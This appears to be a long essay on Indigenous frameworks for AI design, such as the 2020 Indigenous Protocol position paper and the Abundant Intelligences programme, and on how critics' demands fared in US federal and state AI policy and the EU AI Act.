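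As a remedy, Pechawis proposes programming languages grounded in Cree or other Indigenous thought. Indigenous people are about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of the United States', so even in the best case their systems would be a tiny share of the world's AI. Pechawis therefore also imagines teaching self-aware AI systems Indigenous languages and perhaps inviting them to ceremonies. In 2018, Lewis and colleagues thought self-aware machines were a long way off.

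### The 2020 position paper

Lewis, Arista and Kite helped to organise two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019, on 1–2 March and from 26 May to 2 June. The 35 people who accepted invitations were mostly Indigenous and included engineers, artists, language keepers and scholars from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. After 20 months of discussion, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group produced the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), a 205-page collection of essays, stories, poems, design guidelines and notes on a prototype.

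The word "protocol" suited the group because engineers also use it for a standard that lets machines exchange data. Whoever writes such a standard decides what counts as data and as a successful exchange. The group wanted designers to notice that they are making cultural choices and to make them deliberately.

The paper's seven guidelines, which the group called version 1, are not ranked by importance. The hypothetical examples below concern a tool that would advise taro farmers in one Hawaiian valley about their soil.

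| Guideline | Meaning | What it would change in the soil project |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | Design with a specific community, while staying connected to wider concerns | The team starts with this valley's farmers and does not assume the tool will suit another valley |
| Relationality and reciprocity | Build in how humans and non-humans depend on one another | The advice takes account of the stream and later harvests as well as this year's yield |
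| Responsibility, relevance and accountability | Answer first to the community | The farmers, before any funder, judge whether the tool is useful |
| Governance from Indigenous protocols | Base rules for the use, role and rights of AI on the community's customs | Local custom decides who may ask about a particular place |
| The cultural nature of computing | Designers examine their own assumptions | The team writes down where it has treated land simply as property |
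| Ethics across the "extended stack" | Avoid harm at every stage, from extracting materials to returning them to the earth | The budget covers the origin of the chips, the electricity and the disposal of old sensors |
| Data sovereignty | The community controls the collection, analysis and sharing of its data | The farmers hold the soil records and can refuse a fertiliser company |

The guideline on data repeats what OCAP and CARE already require. The guideline on the extended stack is the most demanding, and probably no computer on sale today would meet it. It has become more pressing since 2020, as demand for data centres has grown. *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* (Gabay, 2026) describes the vast amounts of land, energy and water that data centres need. The Seminole Nation's moratorium let its council act on similar concerns without design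 guidelines.

None of the seven guidelines has a threshold, and they can conflict. If the farmers wanted to drain the stream for one good harvest, the guideline on accountability would favour them but the one on reciprocity would not. Communities would have to settle such cases in the more specific versions that the working group expected them to write.

### A translation app and an imagined one

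At the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team spent five days on a prototype called Hua Kiʻi, an app that recognises an object in a picture and gives the Hawaiian word or phrase for it. Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi that eating and going to the beach together became the foundation of the work. The team consulted local language keepers from the start, but it still had to use digital dictionaries with errors from the colonial period and software modules built around other languages. The project showed that such a team could build an app in five days, but that was too little time to show that its methods produced a better one.

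Michael Running Wolf, one of the engineers, also wrote a short story about a future independent Hawaiʻi that requires every visitor to use an AI guide. The guide teaches history and customs, but the state also uses it to punish people for speaking other languages in most public places and to score their behaviour. The story is a useful warning that designers can build a community's values into a system that watches and coerces people. The guidelines would not clearly rule out such a system, since it would be local, accountable to Hawaiians and based on their customs.

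### Building a computer by the steps of a sweat lodge

Kite's essay in the position paper models a design procedure on the sweat lodge ceremony, in which people pray and heal in the steam from heated stones inside a small covered frame. Kite wrote the comparison with her cousin Corey Stover and her aunt Melita Stover Janis, from teachings within their family. Lakota people describe acting ethically as doing things in a Good Way, which includes thinking seven generations ahead.

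1. **Apprenticeship.** A Lakota person first tends the fire at other people's lodges. A computer maker would study with people who know computing, ethics and mining.
2. **Need.** A family or community needs a place to pray or heal. The maker has to explain why anyone needs the device.
3. **Those affected.** The lodge has room for stones, plants, animals, people and spirits. The maker lists the communities near the mines, the materials themselves, the surrounding environment, and the people who build, use or live with the device.
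4. **Materials.** Builders gather sixteen willows, stones, cloth and a buffalo hide, and offer tobacco for what they take. The maker pays fair wages, repairs the land and funds research into devices that need no newly mined material.
5. **Construction.** Builders pray each time they tie two willow poles together. The maker lays out the circuits so that the pattern has a meaning as well as a function, and makes offerings at each step.
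6. **Internal parts.** A trained fire keeper heats the stones. The maker takes similar care over the processor and memory, where the AI may seem to be located.
7. **Waking up.** Singers ask the spirits of the stones for help. The programmer starts the software.
8. **Algorithm.** Songs do the most important work in the lodge. The maker designs the software in a Good Way too, from the training data to the interface.
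9. **Transformation.** Fire, stones and water produce steam. Electric current becomes information that people can understand.
10. **Announcement.** The community holds a feast for the spirit of the new object. The maker names the computer and tells everyone affected what it is and why it exists.
11. **Return.** The stones crumble, and people can reuse the willows, burn them or return them to the earth. The maker designs the device for repair and reuse, and stays responsible for it after its working life.

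The steps on materials and return would change a manufacturer's behaviour most. Corey Stover's rule is not to take what the earth can't replace in a reasonable time, so a builder short of willows should look elsewhere before stripping one stand of trees. The earth can't replace ore that quickly, so the rule, read strictly, would end mining for computers. Kite accepts that some of her proposals are impossible now and others need new research or a radical change in how technology companies operate. Fair pay, land repair and devices that owners can fix are already possible.

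The middle steps are mostly analogies. Comparing a song to an algorithm gives an engineer nothing to do differently, though a Lakota builder may have her own reasons to follow it. Kite's example also gives a weak account of why the device is needed. Its purpose is to host an AI program in an object built in a Good Way, which assumes that somebody should build the AI. A maker who took the question of need seriously would have to be willing to abandon the project at that step.

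Kite's method goes beyond hardware, with eight "protocol streams" for a complete AI system, including data collection, pay, software and oversight, and 11 questions for each. A full review would therefore mean answering 88 questions, which a large project could manage but a team with five days, like the one behind Hua Kiʻi, could not.

### Abundant Intelligences

The workshops led to a much larger programme, Abundant Intelligences, which runs from March 2023 to February 2029. Lewis directs it with Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori language scholar at Massey University in New Zealand. According to the University of Hawaiʻi (2023), Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund awarded it 23 million Canadian dollars (about US$17 million). That averages about US$2.8 million a year, more than twice what DAIR's two largest recent grants provide. The MacArthur Foundation's *Concordia University* page lists another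 $500,000.

The programme began with 37 investigators and collaborators from eight universities and 12 Indigenous community organisations. Its website lists 48 people, 13 universities or research institutes and eight community organisations. The difference may come from how partners were counted, but a fall in the number of community organisations would matter because the programme promises to work from community priorities.

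In *Abundant intelligences* (2024), Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez blame many of AI's failings on a narrow idea of intelligence. Their main example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of it as "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They object that this definition makes intelligence the property of one agent and neglects the culture and relationships that give its actions meaning. They add that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 statement by Linda Gottfredson that also compared racial groups by IQ.

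That history is ugly, but it doesn't make the definition wrong, and Legg and Hutter did not fully agree with Gottfredson. Anyone trying to prevent a disaster needs to know how well a system can achieve goals in unfamiliar conditions. The critics are right that the definition doesn't address who chose the goals or whether they are good.

The programme works through local groups called pods, each with its own plans:

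| Pod | Base | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi | Universities in Lethbridge and London, Canada | AI that draws on Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories and animates virtual versions of important places |
| Hawaiʻi | University of Hawaiʻi West Oʻahu | Advice on soil that combines Hawaiian knowledge with soil science |
| Aotearoa (New Zealand) | Wellington and Palmerston North, with support from Te Hiku Media | Tools for Māori data on language, health and genealogy |
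| Wíhaŋble S'a | Bard College, New York | Wearable technology and art that draw on Lakota design, song and dreams |

Each project is to go through six overlapping phases. Researchers listen to the community, imagine possible systems with it, turn the relevant knowledge into a form computers can use, develop models, test them with knowledge holders, and bring the finished system into community life. The third phase looks like the most difficult. A chant about a valley may record where the water runs, but its meaning can also depend on who sings it and when. A database that recorded only the water's location would lose much of what the programme set out to protect. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between Indigenous knowledge and computing might prove too wide, and that many communities are wary of sharing knowledge with universities.

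The results so far are modest. The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI*, from the Mohawk community of Kahnawà:ke, describes the programme as "still developing" and explains that the 2024 paper set out work done for the funding application. The programme's published descriptions list planned prototypes but give no test results. Most of the technical work is scheduled for the last two years, from March 2027. The programme shows that a government will fund such research, but there is little evidence yet that the research produces better AI.

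### Requirements for environmental projects

Researchers outside Lewis's network have also begun to apply these ideas. Mongabay's *How can Indigenous knowledge reshape AI development?* (2026) reports on a study in the journal *AI and Ethics* about ecological monitoring, where AI is increasingly used. The study uses the Navajo philosophy of *Hózhó*, often translated as balance, harmony or beauty. According to Eco-Business' *AI should draw on Indigenous values to tackle environmental challenges*, the study provides a framework for bringing Indigenous knowledge and values into AI governance and examines how to turn them into practical requirements for individual projects.

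An outsider can check whether a team has met a requirement, so requirements would fix a weakness of the 2020 guidelines. For example, a funder could refuse to pay for wildlife cameras until the people who live there had agreed where to put them, or require a forest-monitoring project to report its energy and water use. But a requirement covers only what its writer thought of, and a team can complete every item on a form and still have a bad relationship with its neighbours. Navajo ideas could guide a project on Navajo land, but a team in the Amazon would need to begin with the people there.

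### Protocols away from their places

The whole approach is hard to scale. Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi that there is "no one-size fits all indigeneity", and *Making Kin with the Machines* leaves open whether frameworks like its own can become general guidelines. The developer of a general-purpose model sold in every country has no single community to answer to. A community could adapt such a model to its own customs, which would satisfy some of the guidelines, but the developer would still control the model's training data, chips and electricity. The approach best suits small tools, which Gebru prefers for different reasons.

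Scale matters less if the aim is for each people to govern its own technology, but it is very important for addressing Pechawis's fear. A well-designed Cree system would not restrain a powerful system that a government or company had built elsewhere.

Outsiders may also use Indigenous terms without forming the relationships behind them. The workshop organisers knew that others often misuse Indigenous ideas by "cherry-picking" them, so they kept the recordings private. Participants also reviewed the paper before publication to make sure it contained nothing they wished to protect. The paper warns that its guidelines can't replace a relationship with a specific community, but companies can still use the language of kinship to describe their chatbots.

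The Indigenous proposals are in tension with the feminist critics' objection to crediting machines with agency. A company whose product hurts someone could use the language of kinship to avoid responsibility, by blaming the product as a relative with a will of its own. Kite's version is harder to abuse because she traces the machine back to its mines and makers, and holds the makers responsible even after people discard it. But the dinner guests' objection still applies, because calling something a relative usually brings a duty of loyalty, and people have good reason not to offer that to a product somebody else controls.

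### Whaanga's question

In *AI*, an essay for the position paper, Whaanga took up a question that Rangi Matamua had put to a gathering of Māori experts: is AI a new "(r)evolution" or a new coloniser? Whaanga counts the control of minds as part of colonisation and, following the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, argues that whoever controls a people's culture also controls how they define themselves. At least half of the world's languages may die out by the end of the century, and Whaanga asks whether AI will speed up the loss.

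Whaanga's example of modern colonialism is Cambridge Analytica, a political firm that harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles without permission. This is weak evidence about Indigenous peoples, since the firm exploited users of every background. Language is a better example. If the best software works only in English, a Māori teenager has one more reason to use English. An outside company could fix this by making excellent software in Māori, as OpenAI partly tried to do with Whisper, but Māori people would then depend on that company for the words their children hear.

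Whaanga leaves the question open, saying no single paper could answer it, but calls for Indigenous peoples to help write the global rules for AI because existing codes rarely discussed their rights. Lewis and colleagues give a related reason for building AI as well. They share many concerns with scholars who want society to use fewer computers, but think that staying out would leave the technology to those who already control it. The Native nations that banned data centres made a different choice about their land, though the bans wouldn't prevent them from building small tools of their own.

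## Writing the agenda into United States policy

Hēmi Whaanga wanted Indigenous peoples to help write the rules for AI. In the United States, scholars of race, gender and technology have had some influence on federal rules, so the country is a good place to test whether governments take up the critics' agenda. This section compares their demands with the wording of each policy and checks whether the policy is binding and still in force. Speeches are poorer evidence, because an official can praise a demand and then leave it out of the regulations.

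### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Data & Society's call in 2023 for binding, rights-based rules started from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The office published it in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it was not a reply to the extinction warnings. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was the office's deputy director for science and society, led the drafting. The Blueprint has five protections:

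- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers consult the people a system will affect, test it before use and keep monitoring it. They have to be willing to withdraw it or never use it at all.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Developers and users check whether a system treats people unjustifiably worse because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait, and publish the results where possible.
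- **Data privacy.** Companies collect only the data they need, and ask permission for specific uses.
- **Notice and explanation.** People learn that an automated system helped to decide something about them, and why.
- **Human alternatives.** People can opt out where appropriate, and can reach a person who is able to fix mistakes.

The announcement by Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) described a year of consultation with hundreds of people, from high school students to chief executives. Timnit Gebru spoke on one of six panels. Joy Buolamwini and Data & Society answered a request for information on biometric technology, as did Google, Palantir and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The endnotes cite Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*.

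The Blueprint's wording matches much of what the critics wanted. Under the Blueprint, developers should describe their training data and what may be missing from it, and independent evaluators should get access that a company cannot withdraw without good reason. People should be able to refuse consent without suffering for it, "to the greatest extent possible", which is close to what the Feminist Data Manifest-No demanded. They should also be able to have their data removed from models trained on it, which OpenAI could not easily have done with the Māori recordings used to train Whisper. The match is weakest on labour, where the Blueprint deals with the surveillance of workers and their management by software, but the "Stochastic Parrots" paper also raised concerns about the people who label data and moderate content.

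The Blueprint has no legal force. Under its opening disclaimer, it is non-binding, is not a statement of government policy, and creates no right enforceable in court. It also does not limit any lawful activity by the police, the military or the intelligence agencies.

### Tribes as communities

The Blueprint's definition of "communities" includes "Tribes, Clans, Bands, Rancherias, Villages, and other Indigenous communities". It notes that American law has sometimes struggled with harm to a whole group, and calls for harm to communities to be assessed and put right, as well as harm to individuals. This approach would have helped the Havasupai, whose members each signed a consent form although nobody asked for the tribe's consent.

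But the same definition covers neighbourhoods, families and online social networks. Tribes are also governments, yet the Blueprint gives them no governing role. Its privacy section relies on individual consent and does not mention Indigenous data, so a tribe would have no say if enough of its members agreed to share their data. The published lists of those consulted include no tribal government, although Amelia Winger-Bearskin, an artist from the Seneca-Cayuga Nation, submitted her own response. The Blueprint therefore fails the first test on Indigenous data sovereignty.

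### Too weak or too broad

Civil rights groups mostly welcomed the Blueprint but objected to its exceptions. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* makes the stronger case that the Blueprint left out law enforcement, including airport security and border officers, where errors lead to arrests and detention. The drafters had a reason to allow some secrecy, since a detective can't always notify a suspect, but that is a reason to delay notice, not to skip testing whether a face-matching system works.

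The US Chamber of Commerce made the opposite complaint. In a statement published by WRAL TechWire, it warned that the definition of "automated systems" could bring basic computing under the same oversight and that some recommendations could "handcuff" American competitiveness. The definition is very broad, but the Blueprint applies only where a system could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, so it covers a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants but not a spell-checker.

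A better objection is that the demand for explainable models could leave patients worse off. Where the consequences are serious, the drafters wanted only models whose full behaviour people can explain in advance, so a hospital might have to give up its most accurate diagnostic software. The drafters also wrote that measures should be proportionate to the harm, but the hospital would have to guess which instruction takes priority.

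### From the White House to the agencies

The protection against algorithmic discrimination went furthest towards becoming law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the budget office to write rules for federal agencies using practices "derived from" the Blueprint, including assessing and reducing algorithmic discrimination. The order also sought guidance on tenant-screening software, the example that Klein and D'Ignazio used to explain data feminism. It took up the existential-risk agenda too, requiring companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

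The agenda became binding, though only on the government's own use of AI, when the budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. An agency using AI that affected people's rights had to look for unfair effects, reduce any discrimination it found, consult affected groups and offer people a human review. If it could not meet these requirements by 1 December 2024, it had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. National security systems were exempt.

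President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025 and three days later called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". On 3 April the budget office replaced its rules with memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to comply. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems, assess their effects, monitor them and offer an appeal, but the memorandum dropped the separate duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Part of the Blueprint's general method therefore survived under a government hostile to its purpose.

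Later that April, Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under that doctrine, a rule that disproportionately harms a protected group can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. Most algorithmic discrimination is of this kind, because courts can seldom find a discriminatory motive behind a software decision.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

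Colorado had meanwhile gone further than Washington by regulating private companies. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The law required anyone who developed or used a high-risk AI system for decisions such as hiring or lending to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact.

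No company ever had to comply with Colorado's AI law. In 2025 legislators failed to amend it but postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and singled out Colorado's. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. Three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

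The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past injustice. The argument against the exemption was the greater threat to Colorado's law, since courts have become very suspicious of racial preferences. The argument against preventing unintentional disparities would threaten far more than one state's AI law, because American employers have had to justify practices with unequal effects since the 1970s.

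Without waiting for a ruling, sponsors in the legislature introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The ACLU of Colorado testified in favour (Colorado General Assembly, hearing record, 2026). The group may have preferred a weaker law to one that a court was about to strike down.

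The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination has disappeared, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. To see what remains, suppose that a landlord in Denver rejects an applicant because of a low screening score:

1. The landlord must have told her beforehand that software would influence the decision. A prominent public notice or link is enough.
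2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the landlord must explain in plain language what part the software played and how she can find out more.
3. She can correct a false eviction record. She can't demand a correction of the score itself, because the law excludes "opinions, predictions, scores".
4. She can ask for a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and must not simply accept the software's answer.
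5. If the landlord ignores all this, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030 the attorney general must first give the landlord 60 days to put things right, where that is possible.

The definition of human review in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is stricter than one might expect from a compromise, and it would help an applicant whose file contains a mistake. It would do much less for an applicant whose file is accurate but whose score is low because the software penalises Black neighbourhoods. She would see only her own rejection and explanation. Finding the pattern requires comparing many applicants, as in *Gender Shades*, and nobody is required to do that any more. She could still sue under older civil rights law, and the developer and landlord can't shift responsibility for discrimination to each other by contract, according to Goodwin's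 *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The legislature also expressly excluded calculators, spell-checkers and ordinary spreadsheets, apparently in response to the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the Blueprint.

Colorado is the most prominent of several cases. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. Texas prohibited building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, so unequal results alone don't break the law. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act so that, from January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect. The Illinois measure, a short addition to a civil rights statute that employers already knew, comes closest to the original agenda.

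### The laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, which it defines roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars in damage. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting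 in 2028.

| Measure | Main duty | Who had to act | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, October 2022 | Five protections | Nobody | Archived |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Rules on discrimination; reports on the largest models | Agencies and some developers | Revoked January 2025 |
| Budget-office rules, March 2024 | Find and reduce discrimination, or stop | Federal agencies | Replaced April 2025 |
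| Colorado SB 24-205, May 2024 | Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189, May 2026 | Notice, correction, human review | Developers and users of decision software | Due to start January 2027 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Reasonable care against catastrophe | Developers of the costliest models | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Published framework, incident reports | Large frontier developers | In force |
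| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports | Large frontier developers | Due to start January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Due to start January 2027 |

### Why the catastrophic-risk laws lasted

Catastrophic-risk laws have fared better than laws against algorithmic discrimination. Three large states have passed catastrophic-risk laws and none has repealed one, while the most ambitious law against algorithmic discrimination was scrapped before anyone had to comply with it. But the subject of the laws may matter less than what they require.

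Legislators in California and Colorado gave up on requiring companies to prevent harm from AI and settled for requiring disclosure. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them. In Colorado, a duty of care to prevent discrimination failed, and a disclosure law then passed almost unanimously.

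The number of companies affected explains less. SB 1047 would have covered only a handful of developers and still failed, while Colorado's new law covers employers, banks, insurers and landlords across the state and passed easily. Broad coverage probably did make the 2024 Colorado law harder to defend, since every business that used hiring software had a reason to complain.

The industry accepted SB 53 partly because its duties are lighter than those in SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and several leading developers had already published safety frameworks, so the law mostly required them to continue. A critic could fairly take this as a sign that SB 53 changes little. Illinois's audits will be a better test, because an outside auditor can find that a company has broken its own rules.

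Harm-centred laws also suffered from a political dispute that catastrophic-risk laws don't raise. Duties about discrimination involve race and sex, and the Trump administration regards disparate-impact rules as illegal favouritism. A duty to report that a model helped somebody make a pathogen doesn't prompt that objection. There are too few laws to compare to say exactly how much each cause contributed, but the federal intervention in Colorado is hard to explain without the dispute over discrimination rules.

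The two kinds of law also protect different employees. SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but it generally would not protect a researcher who raised the concerns in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" about bias, cost and undocumented data.

### Congress and the state laws

Congress could still displace both kinds of law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year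 preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

That wording fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act much better than Colorado's law, which governs how businesses use software to make decisions. So the two laws that have fared best so far may be more exposed to this draft than Colorado's, though federal rules would still cover their subject.

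Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Colorado had repealed a duty of care, and Newsom had vetoed one. The power to block a model would be stronger than anything in the three state laws on catastrophic risk, and it would give legal force to the Blueprint's idea that testing may end in a decision not to release. How much the draft would help a rejected tenant depends on whether "unsafe" includes discriminatory, and on how many state protections it overrides. In November New York opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act, so its officials evidently expected their law to take effect.

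## Writing the agenda into the EU AI Act

Colorado repealed companies' duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The European Union has kept its broader law, which bans some uses of AI, but has postponed the duties that would help people rejected by software. Other governments had mostly issued guidelines without legal force, such as the White House's Blueprint. The EU chose binding rules, as Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

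### How the Act sorts AI

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people's behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated settings. It sets conditions on a longer list of high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit, public benefits, policing, migration, the courts, and the safety of products such as medical devices. The developer of a high-risk system has to test and document it and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, also has duties. Most other AI software is subject to few or no requirements.

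General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, since the same model can write a poem and screen a benefits claim. Their developers therefore have separate duties: they must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They have further duties if a model carries "systemic risk", which roughly means that its abilities are advanced enough for its failures to damage health, safety, rights or society across the EU. In that case, they must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

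Regulators presume systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach this threshold in about 12 days. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can try to show that the model carries no such risk. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter set no numerical threshold, but it called for a halt, whereas crossing the Act's threshold leads only to tests and paperwork.

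### The coalition of 2021

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the national governments then amended it. In November 2021, 120 organisations published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, with nine goals and detailed amendments for each. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) lists the drafters, who included digital rights groups, the European Disability Forum and PICUM, a network that works for undocumented migrants. The signatories included the European Network Against Racism, the Catalan feminist technology group DonesTech, the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, the Movement of Asylum Seekers in Ireland and a union of app drivers. The Future of Life Institute also signed, 16 months before it published its pause letter.

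No Indigenous organisation signed, and the Act gives the Sámi, an Indigenous people whose homeland includes parts of Finland and Sweden, no authority over data about them.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), which led the coalition, told Computer Weekly that the Act needed, at a minimum, a full ban on biometric identification in public, a ban on predictive policing, impact assessments before use, and redress for people harmed by AI. The final text only partly meets each of these demands.

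| What the coalition asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| A ban on identifying people in public by their faces or bodies, live or from recordings, by anyone | A ban on live use by police, with exceptions; identification from recordings is high-risk |
| A ban on predicting crime with AI | A ban on predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
| A ban on emotion recognition | A ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
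| A ban on AI that scores migrants in ways that restrict asylum or make procedures unfair | No ban; such systems are high-risk |
| An impact assessment by every user of a high-risk system | Assessments by public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, and life and health insurers |
| A public register of every high-risk use | Public authorities register their uses, but police and migration entries are not public |
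| A right to an explanation | Granted for most listed high-risk uses |
| Complaints that trigger an investigation | Complaints that authorities take into account |
| No exemption for the EU's own large databases, including those on migrants | Older databases have until the end of 2030 |

*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits EDRi, Access Now and similar groups with an important role in protecting fundamental rights, and notes that the final Act bans more practices than the Commission proposed. The coalition gained less than the number of bans suggests, because the exceptions are large. Police may use live face recognition to look for trafficking victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. San Francisco's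 ban on face recognition by its own agencies was simpler. But the EU exceptions apply only where national law allows them, so campaigners can still win a full ban in their own country.

The ban on predictive policing covers predictions about individuals. It does not cover software that predicts which streets will have burglaries, although police using such software can also send more officers to the same poor neighbourhoods.

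*Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* bans using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The coalition had also asked for a ban on categorising people by gender identity, but the Act does not include one. A company may still sell software that sorts faces into male and female, like the three products in *Gender Shades*, though regulators would probably treat it as high-risk.

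### Police, migration and national security

Migrants' groups got the least of what they wanted. PICUM helped write the demand for a ban on scoring asylum seekers, but the Act still lets governments do it. The public can't look up which border forces use such software, because those entries go into a restricted section of the register. It is hard to see how an asylum seeker could exploit merely knowing that a government scores applications, though there is a case for keeping some police tools secret, since suspects could learn to evade them.

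The coalition made no demand about national security in 2021, when the Commission's draft exempted only military systems. National governments widened the exemption, and the final Act excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could therefore cover face recognition software used by a city police force but not the same software used by an intelligence service. As the final negotiations began, the groups issued another statement, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, again warning of mass surveillance and of AI that violates the right to claim asylum.

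### A benefits office assesses its software

The fundamental rights impact assessment was one of the coalition's proposals, so it is a good test of how much power the Act gives affected people. Suppose a town's benefits office wants software to score applications for housing support and send the highest-scoring ones to an investigator. The Act classifies this software as high-risk because it helps a public authority decide who gets an essential benefit. Software that does only a minor or preparatory task can sometimes avoid this label, but not if it profiles individuals, as this software does.

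The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out what the office must do before first use:

1. Describe how staff will use the software. Here, a high score delays payment until an investigator has looked at the case.
2. State for how long and how often the office will use it.
3. Identify the groups it is likely to affect, such as single mothers, disabled people and recent migrants.
4. Set out the specific risks to those groups, using information from the developer. If the software learned from past investigations that concentrated on single mothers, it will probably flag them more often, and a family waiting for its money could lose its home.
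5. Describe the human oversight, including who can overrule a score.
6. Decide what to do if the harm happens, including who is responsible and how people can complain.
7. Send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to write.

The office must also register its use of the software in the EU database, with a summary of the assessment, and tell applicants that it uses the software in decisions about them.

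Single mothers appear in steps 3 and 4 as a category, but nobody has to consult them. Under Recital 96, offices "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but this is optional, and recitals explain a law without adding duties to it. The authority receives the results but doesn't have to approve them, so an office could identify a serious risk, write down its plan and start using the software. The American budget office's rules of March 2024 were stricter on both points while they were in force.

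An office can also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on the developer's own. That saves a small town a lot of work, but the developer has little reason to dwell on the dangers of software it wants to sell. The office has to update the assessment only if it thinks something has changed.

Offices can do more than the Act requires, and could invite claimants to help decide whether to buy the software at all. The people Lin and colleagues interviewed about "AI for social good" projects wanted to be involved at that stage. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have published a guide to help organisations treat the assessment as more than a formality, which will help offices that already want to listen to claimants (CADE, *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*).

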